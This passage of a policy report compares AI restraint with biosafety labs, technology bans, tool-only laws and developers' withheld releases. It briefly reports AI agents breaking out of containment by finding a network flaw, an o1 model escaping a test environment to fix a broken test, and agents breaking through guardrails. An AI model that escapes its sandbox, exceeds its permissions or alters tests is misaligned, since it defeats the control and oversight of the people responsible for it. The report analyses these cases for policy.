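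AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators lean towards refusal because they are blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Restricting use can slow development, because engineers learn by building. American nuclear plants stopped getting cheaper around 1970, partly because companies built so few.

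Its biggest caveat is that perhaps no one was truly tempted to break the restriction. Society would have gained trillions of dollars from faster vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. A restriction meets less resistance when it blocks a small benefit to everyone than when it stops a particular company from getting rich.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better test, because someone had estimated the companies' loss before the ban. According to Harrison, a 2010 law extending the life of German reactors offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, huge protests and the threat of losing state elections persuaded Chancellor Angela Merkel to reverse course. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, despite high energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany therefore took a large, known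 profit away from powerful companies and kept to that decision for twelve years. But it could replace nuclear power with other electricity, and neighbouring France kept running its reactors. Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case study, so his estimates of how much the protesters contributed are little more than informed guesses.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thinks AI is best compared with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and printing, which eventually spread almost everywhere. Harrison replies that lone inventors developed most of those, whereas a handful of giant companies are building the most advanced AI. He also asks how long the spread took. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press of its own until 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. Such a delay would be a failure for someone who wanted to ban printing forever, but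 it is far longer than the pause most advocates want for AI.

### How AI compares

Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, and it depends on specialised chips that even fewer companies can make. But a finished model, like PGP, is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the option of restraint if they allow the release of systems that others could modify into dangerous ones. Checking would be harder than for nuclear plants because, as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for the most advanced models that companies would accept, as DuPont accepted new coolants. Companies can also easily capture the benefits of AI, and Maas adds that it earns money at every stage of its development, unlike the long and uncertain projects that governments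 have found easiest to cancel. No AI treaty yet penalises outsiders or pays poorer countries to join. China and the United States would both have to belong, or members would face the same choice as Russia's neighbours did over landmines. The ozone hole alarmed governments before CFCs had done their worst damage, whereas the AI attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did little economic harm and has so far led mostly to voluntary promises. On most of these conditions, AI looks closer to encryption than to CFCs, with hardware the main exception.

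## High-containment biology laboratories as a precedent

Since the 1970s, scientists have studied some of the deadliest known viruses in sealed laboratories, increasingly under legal supervision. These laboratories are a closer precedent for AI isolation than most technology bans are, because the scientists keep working with the viruses they isolate. Anthropic also modeled the "AI safety levels" it announced in 2023 on them.

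### Suits, filters and air that flows inward

American laboratories follow a scale of four biosafety levels, described in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. Many other countries use a similar scale. At level 1, staff in lab coats and gloves handle microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 4 (BSL-4) is for agents that spread easily through the air and may cause life-threatening disease with no vaccine or treatment. Scientists also work with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, at this level.

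A BSL-4 laboratory first separates the virus from the people handling it. In a cabinet laboratory, the virus stays inside sealed boxes and workers reach in through attached gloves. In a suit laboratory, each worker wears a full-body suit with its own air supply. Air pressure is higher inside the suit than in the room, so air flows out through a tear instead of carrying the virus in. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found 41 suit laboratories, seven cabinet laboratories and one that used both.

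The room works the opposite way, with fans keeping its pressure below that of the surrounding building so that air leaks inward. *How Texas Biomed Provides BSL-4 Safety*, a page by the equipment maker Labconco, describes the same principle inside the cabinets. Exhaust air passes through two fine filters in a row. Each should stop at least 99.97% of particles, even of the size that is hardest to catch. If the filters work independently, the pair lets through at most 0.03% of 0.03%, or about one particle in 11 million.

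Staff sterilise solid waste and waste water before either leaves the building, and people in suits leave through a chemical shower. Staff need long training because most of these barriers fail if someone forgets to replace a filter or carries out a tube of virus that is still alive.

### What makes a laboratory comply

GAO points out that the American manual defining the four levels is only advice. The legally binding rules are separate and cover "select agents", a government list of dangerous microbes and toxins that includes anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Congress first regulated shipments of these agents after a white supremacist ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995. It extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

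A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent has to tell the government which agent it wants, what work it plans, which rooms it will use, and who will have access. The FBI checks each person's records and repeats the check every three years. Inspectors visit before the government issues a certificate. Afterwards the laboratory needs permission to add a room, start a new line of work or send a sample elsewhere, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. An inspection checklist from the City of Boston (2021) includes the central federal requirement, that a laboratory's procedures be "sufficient to contain" the agent, so a laboratory can't defend itself by showing that it followed inadequate procedures.

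The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, reports that 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024, eight of them for work at level 4. The number of people with access was 8,902. That year the programme barred another 18 people after FBI checks and carried out 196 inspections. Registration can take years, and one of the seven new registrations approved in 2024 had been pending since 2019.

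Laboratories also reported 273 "releases" that year, none of which made anyone ill. The term covers needlestick injuries and spills as well as escapes from the building. Most reports came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that may find a dangerous microbe in a patient's sample.

A laboratory that breaks the rules normally has 30 days to fix the problem or agree a longer plan. In urgent cases, the government can immediately suspend work on one agent, by one researcher or in one room, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. It can also withdraw the laboratory's entire registration, and serious violations can lead to fines or prison. It suspended nobody in 2024, which could mean that laboratories were careful or that inspectors were lenient. But it has used these powers against important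 institutions. In 2007 it halted all select-agent work at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report infections among its staff and later paid $1 million. In 2019 it stopped such work at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, partly because of problems with sterilising waste water.

The programme reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill. That record excludes Malcolm Casadaban, a Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009, because the rules exempted the weakened strain he was working with.

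Few countries supervise their laboratories this closely. The King's College London report counted 51 BSL-4 laboratories in operation at the start of 2023, three under construction and 15 planned, across 27 countries. Only seven of the 27 scored high on overall oversight. Twenty-one did well on preventing accidents, 12 on preventing theft and misuse, and one, Canada, on supervising research that could help someone make a weapon. India, with two BSL-4 laboratories running and four more planned, scored 11 points out of 48. The scores overstate oversight in some countries because they measure which laws exist, not whether anyone enforces them.

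International supervision is weaker still. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) states that no country has to report its BSL-4 laboratories internationally. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to declare them every year, but the promise is only politically binding and nobody punishes a country for breaking it. Of the 27 countries, nine published their declarations, 16 filed them privately and two filed none.

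### Four escapes and the rules that followed

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox. She died in September. Her mother caught the disease but survived. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had reached Parker through an air duct, though a court later doubted this. The laboratory fell short of the World Health Organization's standards and was due to close within months. Britain then required laboratories to notify its safety regulator before handling the most dangerous pathogens. Other countries destroyed or handed over their smallpox stocks, and since the mid-1980s only one American and one Russian laboratory have officially held the virus.

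Anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people downwind. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to America, said that a worker had removed a clogged exhaust filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992. There is no public record of the plant changing a safety rule. But foreign suspicions about the outbreak helped lead members of the Biological Weapons Convention to agree on the yearly declarations in 1986.

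The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in three places soon after the 2003 epidemic ended. A student in Singapore caught it that September from a contaminated sample of another virus. In December a researcher in Taiwan caught it in a BSL-4 laboratory while cleaning up a spill without proper protection. Neither infected anyone else. In spring 2004, researchers in Beijing took virus they wrongly believed to be dead into an ordinary laboratory. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one infected researcher died. China introduced national rules for laboratories handling pathogens that November, and Singapore passed a law on dangerous microbes in 2005.

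In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which is harmless to people but devastating to farms, broke out near Pirbright in southern England. Investigators traced it to a site shared by a government-funded institute and Merial, a vaccine company. Live virus had probably leaked from an old drain into soil that vehicles then carried off the site. The two organisations and the government had been arguing for years about who should pay to replace the pipes. The disease reached eight farms, and officials culled more than 1,500 animals. The agriculture department had both licensed the site and funded the institute, so after a review, Britain gave the inspections to its independent safety regulator.

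In at least three of these cases, people had neglected or bypassed a precaution that would probably have worked. Only the Taiwanese infection happened at BSL-4. Regulation also tended to come after the accident it might have prevented, so if AI rules follow this pattern, an accident will come first. Smallpox and SARS were caught early enough to contain, but the first serious AI accident might not be.

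### The American pause on gain-of-function research

BSL-4 rules allow dangerous work to continue under supervision, whereas a pause stops it. Biology also has a modern example of a pause, in gain-of-function research. This research gives a pathogen new abilities, for instance by making a bird flu virus spread between mammals, so that scientists can learn which natural mutations to watch for and help prevent a pandemic. Critics fear that the altered virus could escape and start one.

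In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked scientists already doing it to stop voluntarily. That summer, government laboratories may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The pause halted 21 projects at first, but officials later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing such research before paying for it.

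This pause lasted just over three years and ended roughly as planned, once a review system was ready. But it applied only to federally funded research, so private companies and foreign governments could carry on. It also had many exemptions, as we would expect if the erosion argument were right.

Events since then fit that argument less well, because the government has tried to tighten the rules. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to end federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The deadline passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

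The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than 14 months after the order. It forbids federal funding for research likely to make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if the results could seriously harm society. Scientists must declare whether their project might qualify, and an independent body reviews borderline proposals before any money is paid. The same body can audit up to a quarter of the "no" declarations each year. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces something dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

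The policy still doesn't ban privately funded work, which would need a new law. It also mostly exempts research done purely on computers, including the use of software to design new pathogens. It may not last, because a new administration can discard years of preparation in a day, as happened with the 2024 policy. The NIH is also rewriting the general safety rules that grew out of the Asilomar conference. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biological hazards while relaxing them for low-risk work.

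### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

High-containment biology refutes the idea that people always abandon isolation once it becomes expensive. America's newest animal-disease laboratory, in Kansas, cost about $1.25 billion, and work in an air-supplied suit is slow and tiring. The two official smallpox stocks belong to rival states, yet both have accepted international inspections for decades. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a virologist contrasts her field with others that handle danger: "We do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks." The prohibition matters most, because AI developers faced no such law when they connected their models.

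But no biologist profits from letting a virus out. A laboratory can sell a vaccine or publish a discovery while the virus stays in the freezer, so isolation adds expense and delay but doesn't destroy its product. A company makes money from an AI agent by letting it act on the outside world, and would have little left to sell if it cut the agent off completely. Merial is a partial exception, since it grew live virus for profit, but it made nothing from the leak. The cost of new drains was enough to delay repairs at Pirbright, and AI companies would have a far stronger financial reason to lobby against containment itself.

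Isolated AI used for research would be a better match. A company could keep a model offline and publish the medicine it designed, much as a virologist publishes a result. But, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their example of Alice, the design itself could be dangerous. A virologist's paper can also be dangerous, which is why the 2026 policy lists restrictions on sharing information among its safeguards. The AI case differs because the model being contained would itself choose what goes into the published design.

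A virus also doesn't look for weaknesses. A filter that stops it once will keep stopping it unless the equipment changes, so an inspection provides some evidence about the following months. OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in network software in July 2026 because they were searching for a way through. Someone inspecting AI containment would therefore have to test it against active attempts to escape, and repeat the tests whenever a more capable model arrived. Past laboratory accidents make this more worrying, since pathogens escaped without any planning.

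AI is also harder to contain because it is easier to copy. Scientists have rebuilt some viruses from published genetic sequences, but that takes skill and equipment, whereas a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are as easy to copy as PGP was. Select-agent inspectors can count vials, but a similar count wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be there.

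### Safety levels without a licensor

Anthropic based its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety scale. Level 1 covers systems that pose no serious risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 3 covers models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, and requires stronger security and safeguards against misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar schemes under other names.

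Borrowing from biosafety was useful because it committed Anthropic to deciding, before it built a more dangerous model, which precautions that model would need. But the company borrowed from the advisory manual and left out the licences and inspections that give biosafety its legal force.

| | US select-agent laboratory | Anthropic's AI safety levels |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how dangerous the thing is | The government, through a published list | The company, through its own tests |
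| Who allows the work to start | The government, after an inspection | The company |
| Who checks afterwards | Government inspectors, sometimes unannounced | The company, and outsiders it invites |
| What has to stay inside | The pathogen | The weights, though customers can use the model over the internet |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Loss of registration, fines, prison | None under the company's policy |

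A biologist applying for a licence usually knows which microbe the lab will hold, but a developer starting a training run doesn't know exactly what the finished model will be able to do. In this respect training resembles gain-of-function research more than ordinary BSL-4 work, so the 2026 biology policy may be the better template. That policy requires a review before the work begins and an immediate halt if the result is more dangerous than expected. An AI company can promise to do both, but it can also change its promise later, as Anthropic has done several times with its own policy.

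An outside licensor would have to be independent as well as powerful. A government that licensed AI models while buying them for its own army would have much the same conflict of interest as Britain's agriculture department had at Pirbright.

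## Can a law confine AI to answering questions or serving as a tool?

A law that confined AI to answering questions, or to serving as a tool, would need to distinguish AI that answers from AI that acts as clearly as biosafety rules specify which microbes a laboratory may hold. Researchers have tried to build that distinction into AI, but legislators have mostly not tried to define it. The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in force, doesn't define an agent.

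### What each proposal would allow

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as differing in a single instruction, which tells a tool to display the best action and an agent to carry it out. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he wrote that programmers can separate calculating an action from executing it in almost all modern software, so they can choose the version that only displays the action. A tool-only law would require them to choose that version.

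An oracle, which may only answer questions, works best on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large primes to confirm that they are the factors of a number, but might take years to find them. Gwern lists Bostrom's worries that an oracle designed to give correct answers might steer its users towards easy questions or change the world to make it more predictable, and that even one that worked perfectly would give its owner a dangerous amount of power.

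Eric Drexler suggested another arrangement in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Companies would offer many AI services, each doing one bounded job, such as translating a text or checking a design. Together they could do most of what people want from a general AI. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expected narrow tools to win commercially despite the advantages of agents. He did not dismiss the dangers of agents, and called their importance "assumed, not debated" in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. His report is more a forecast than a proposal for a law, but a government could build on it by licensing AI for one task at a time.

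The most detailed recent design is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals (preferences for one outcome over another) and affordances (ways of acting on the world). A chess program has a goal because it favours winning over losing, but a program trained only to match its data does not. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only affordance would be reporting probabilities.

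Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has since published a formal safety case for this design, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero argues that training would not teach the system to manipulate people, because developers would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. To do serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. LawZero proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce such a system, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The safety case does not cover agents that someone builds on top of the system.

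Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would allow much more. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence "must not be built" until developers can guarantee that they are secure. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive, so it would stay legal. Bengio and colleagues also think people might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' abilities are limited enough.

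### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern thinks any restriction of AI to tools will be unstable because agents are more useful and learn better. One reason he gives for their usefulness is speed. Suppose an AI takes ten seconds to recommend a trade and a person takes ten seconds to approve it. A rival who removes the person trades twice as fast. If both firms then get an AI that needs only one second, the supervised firm takes 11 seconds per trade and its rival takes one. The supervised firm's relative disadvantage therefore grows as the AI improves.

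The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which humans played with the help of programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that a program can learn from fewer examples when it chooses them itself. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly 100 randomly chosen examples to locate the point to within 0.01. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only seven, since 2^7 is 128. Gwern argues that the same advantage appears throughout machine learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman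 by playing against itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, that engineers can't keep an AI docile just by deciding to. They expect that training an AI to be effective will make it behave more like an agent. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of a test environment to fix a broken test.

The learning argument supports less than Gwern concludes from it. An AI can choose which example to study next, or learn as AlphaGo did by placing stones on a simulated board, without sending email or moving money. A law could allow that kind of learning and forbid those outside actions. Bengio and colleagues also argue that scientists could use the probabilities from their system, Scientist AI, to choose informative experiments without training an agent to choose them. Critics reply that leading models are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that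 Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter.

The argument about usefulness is stronger, and the end of isolation is consistent with it, although no law required isolation. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Bengio's plans illustrate that pressure. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, a strict tool-only law would ban his agent along with less safe ones.

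### How ordinary code turns answers into actions

A model that can only answer questions becomes part of an agent when another program carries out its answers. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) describes the loop that does this. Booking a train ticket might go as follows.

1. The program sends the model the user's goal, a list of available commands, and a question about what to do next.
2. The model answers with a line of text, such as "search trains to Leeds on Friday".
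3. The program recognises the command and runs the search.
4. It adds the results to the earlier text, sends everything back to the model, and asks again.
5. The model answers "buy the 9.15 ticket", and the program pays with the user's card.
6. The program stops when the model answers that the task is complete.

The model has produced only answers, and a competent programmer could write a simple version of this loop in an afternoon. The model doesn't need a memory either. Osmond and Jego explain that it stays unchanged throughout and seems to remember earlier steps only because the program keeps sending them back to it.

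Limiting the output to probabilities would not solve the problem. A program could list three actions and query the AI for the probability that each would achieve the user's goal. If the probabilities were 20%, 70% and 40%, the program would carry out the second action, check the result, and query the AI again. One line of somebody else's code would then supply the preference that Bengio and colleagues had removed from the AI. They acknowledge that a user could turn their system into an agent in much this way, deliberately or by accident.

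Bengio and colleagues' remedy is a guardrail, in which the same kind of AI estimates the probability that an answer will cause harm and withholds the answer if that probability is above a set threshold. This could work while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but someone with a copy of the model could leave the guardrail out. The researchers write that technical measures need support from legislation and international treaties.

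A person can also supply the missing step, like Alice in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal will use every resource the user has, including the AI, so the plan may recommend putting the AI in charge. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a similar worry, that a question about curing cancer could produce instructions that include building an agent. Someone still has to agree in both cases, but people who trust an AI's advice may agree without much thought.

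### What European law says about agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says the AI Act deliberately doesn't mention agents. Legislators defined "AI system" broadly to avoid revising the law whenever engineers changed their designs. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions cover agents. An agent is typically an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people therefore apply to agents too. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk", a status that brings stricter duties. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

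None of this confines AI to being a tool. A company can sell an agent in Europe, and its duties depend largely on what the agent does. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that writes software mostly faces transparency rules, even though both may run the same model in the same loop.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the Act relies heavily on a system's intended use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They welcome the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and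 foreseeable. A tool-only law would need a similar provision, or companies could sell agents labelled as tools.

Gardhouse and colleagues also found that responsibility for an agent is badly divided. One company may make the model, another may add the loop and the tools, and a third may use the agent. The model's maker can't foresee every tool others will connect to it, and the user can't examine how the model works. Rules that treat each model or system as a separate finished product are likely to miss dangers that arise only when people put the parts together.

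Nannini and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion, arguing that a high-risk agent can't currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. If regulators agreed, the Act would in effect ban those agents without defining them. But the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so regulators haven't yet had to decide. Liability is also unsettled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly addressing liability for an autonomous agent's actions, and that courts and lawyers were stretching older rules with inconsistent results.

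Osmond and Jego looked beyond Europe, compared eleven official and private descriptions of agents, and found them both too broad and too narrow. For instance, the EU's data protection supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, which leaves out a single model able to change a live database. Other bodies describe agents as reasoning and making judgements. Osmond and Jego think this language distracts regulators from what engineers control, such as the loop, the agent's permissions, and the sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the agent's code can reach).

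They also reject levels of autonomy, because in their view a system either has the loop or lacks it. This goes too far. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels, using the example of arranging a meeting. At the lowest level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the third, the AI schedules the meeting itself, and at the fourth it also monitors people's calendars and reschedules when they change. Systems at the third and fourth levels could use the same loop, but the one at the fourth would have many more chances to make a mistake that nobody notices.

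### One definition and three programs

Osmond and Jego offer a definition of an agentic system for legislators to adopt or adapt. They describe a system that pursues set goals by planning and carrying out several steps. It uses tools, external systems or other agents, and needs minimal human intervention once someone has set its objectives. It also adapts to human feedback and operates within instructions and guardrails. They did not propose banning all systems that fit this definition, but suppose a tool-only law banned them all.

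| Part of the definition | Chatbot with search | Coding assistant | Automatic trading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and carries out several steps | Yes, it runs several searches | Yes, it writes, tests and corrects code | It follows fixed rules without planning |
| Uses tools or outside systems | A search engine | Files and a command line | A stock exchange |
| Needs minimal human intervention | Yes | Depends on a setting | Yes |
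| Adapts to human feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result under the ban | Illegal | Illegal when it runs unsupervised | Legal |

A chatbot is the clearest example of a system the law would ban by mistake. A user asks which pushchair to buy, and the model searches, reads some reviews, searches again and recommends one. It has only answered a question, which the law was supposed to protect, but it planned its searches and nobody approved each one. OpenAI's *WebGPT* from 2021 would probably be illegal too.

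A user can change a coding assistant's status under a tool-only law by changing a setting. Many of these assistants can either ask before running each command or run them all unsupervised. A programmer who approved 300 commands in an afternoon without reading them would comply with the law, while a more careful colleague who let the assistant work alone in a sealed test environment would break it.

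The trading program is not covered because its programmers wrote fixed rules and it neither plans nor responds to feedback. Yet such software can do great damage before anyone intervenes. In August 2012, a faulty program at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. In Aguirre's view, the omission would be correct because a trading program is autonomous but not general, but it would be a serious gap in a law against any software that acts without supervision.

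The last part of the definition requires an agent to operate within its guardrails. A company could therefore argue that a system that broke through its guardrails, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, was not legally an agent. A court would probably reject this argument, but a careful drafter would leave the phrase out.

A better definition might cover any software that can change something outside itself without a person approving the change. This would make the chatbot legal and bring both the trading program and the unsupervised coding assistant under the law, but it would also cover a thermostat. Adding Aguirre's requirement of generality would exclude the thermostat. However, it would again exclude the trading program, and someone would have to decide how general is too general. A coding assistant can write and run a program for almost any task a computer can do, so it is far more general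 than its name suggests.

### Four places to apply a rule

A legislature doesn't have to rely on one definition. It could regulate how developers train models, which models they release, the software that runs the loop, or the permissions that users grant.

| Where the rule applies | Who must obey it | What an inspector could observe | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A few large developers | Training records, practice tasks and what earns a reward | Describe agent training as practice in coding; add it cheaply later |
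| Model release | Developers that sell or publish models | How the model performs when testers connect it to tools | Use the model privately; download one released abroad |
| Software that runs the loop | Software companies and individual programmers | The code and activity logs of commercial products | Write a private loop or copy a free one |
| Permissions | Organisations and people who use agents | Accounts, spending limits, approvals and logs | Lend the agent a human's password; approve everything unread |

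Regulators would have the fewest parties to watch at the training stage, but counting a developer's chips doesn't reveal what it rewards its models for. An inspector would have to read the training tasks and judge whether a long programming exercise teaches a model to write code or to pursue goals, though it probably teaches both. A ban on rewarding models for completing long tasks might still make agents less capable. It wouldn't eliminate them, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, even a model trained only to predict text can pursue goals if someone puts it in a suitable loop.

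Inspectors could test at release whether a model could become an agent. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's rules for general-purpose models already expects developers to evaluate their most powerful models with tools attached, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe. But nearly all capable models would fail such a test, so a strict rule would ban the best chatbots as well.

Osmond and Jego want regulators to pay more attention to the loop, which makes sense for commercial products. But a complete ban based on the loop would fail, because the loop is short, useful and easy to copy. Governments would face the same problem they had with encryption software, and in America they might face the same argument that code is protected speech. Large companies obeyed the encryption controls, though, and would probably obey a ban on the loop. Most people use whatever product a large company offers,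 so a ban on selling agents could greatly reduce the use of agents even if skilled programmers kept building their own.

An agent's permissions directly determine what it can damage. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A spending limit would have reduced the loss without requiring a definition of an agent. Banks and email providers could enforce such limits, for example by refusing large payments that a person hasn't confirmed. A regulator could supervise a few thousand banks more easily than millions of users.

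Permissions can still allow more than they appear to. The Canadian guide describes an agent that is allowed only to draft replies to requests for help. In some ticketing systems, replying to or forwarding a request also closes it, so the agent starts closing unresolved requests. The guide recommends blocking such actions in advance, giving each agent its own identity, and keeping logs that the agent can't alter.

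### Requiring a human decision in named uses

A narrower law could require a person to make certain decisions, whatever software prepared them. EU data protection law already restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and Nannini and colleagues list this rule among those that apply to AI recruitment agents. An inspector would need to establish who rejected the applicant and whether that person could have decided otherwise, but not whether the employer's software contains a loop.

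The Canadian guide applies a similar idea to the government's own work. It advises departments to include a human check before an agent sends, publishes, approves or spends anything, unless the effect is small and easy to reverse. It also recommends that each agent have a named person accountable for it and an off switch outside its control. A legislature could make these recommendations mandatory in one field at a time, such as hospitals, courts or welfare offices, and correct its mistakes before moving to the next.

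The main danger is that the human decision becomes a formality. According to the guide, busy staff may start treating an AI's recommendations as decisions. Logs would reveal the worst cases, such as an official who decided 960 applications in an eight-hour day, an average of one every 30 seconds. A regulator could also test the supervision directly by inserting deliberately faulty recommendations and counting how many the official caught.

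Such a rule is easiest to keep where speed matters little. An employer benefits from rejecting applicants in a second instead of a day, but seldom loses its business to a faster rival. A trading firm might, so Gwern's argument applies fully to trading. There, a legislature can instead require limits that work at machine speed. European financial rules already require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

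Rules about named uses bind only organisations that put agents to work openly, so they would not have prevented the July 2026 breakout.

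## How long developers withheld capabilities on safety grounds

Several AI developers kept dangerous capabilities from the public for periods ranging from two weeks to more than two years, though no law required it. These cases are a more direct test of voluntary restraint than the end of isolation, because the developers said that a release could do real harm, whereas they thought the danger was small when they connected their models to the web.

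Three intervals help show what each restraint achieved: the time until the company released the capability to everyone, until a rival had something comparable, and until someone published comparable open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run. Each interval starts when the company first had the capability or, if it hasn't disclosed that date, when it announced the restriction.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

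In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The largest had 1,558 million. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes this as a staged release, which left time to study the risks of each version before publishing the next. OpenAI worried that people would misuse the larger models, according to a passage that VentureBeat quotes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the company released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the largest in November.

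In August OpenAI said it would probably publish the largest model within a few months, unless misuse of the August version or a partner's research changed its mind. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also admitted that motivated people could build similar models without its help.

CSET reports that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 wholly or partly while OpenAI was withholding it. One was Connor Leahy, who signed the 2023 pause letter as head of Conjecture. He announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but then changed his mind. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own model of the same size, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The outside copies and the low level of observed harm both favoured release, and it is hard to say which mattered more. OpenAI was not selling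 GPT-2, so it lost little revenue by waiting.

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Amodei later said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was, or whether it wanted to be the company that started a race.

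OpenAI started the race anyway with ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Claude's release came nine months to a year after the model was trained, so Amodei is presumably counting his six months from when it was ready to sell. Anthropic explained the release by saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A rival's release therefore ended Anthropic's restraint, as the erosion argument would predict, but it also removed one of the reasons for waiting. Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences".

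Anthropic may also have given up a broader restraint. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's claim that the company's leaders let investors and staff believe it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier. If the critic is right, the company gave up the restraint without announcing it. But an impression given in private conversations is hard to date, or even to tell from a misunderstanding.

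### Voices and faces

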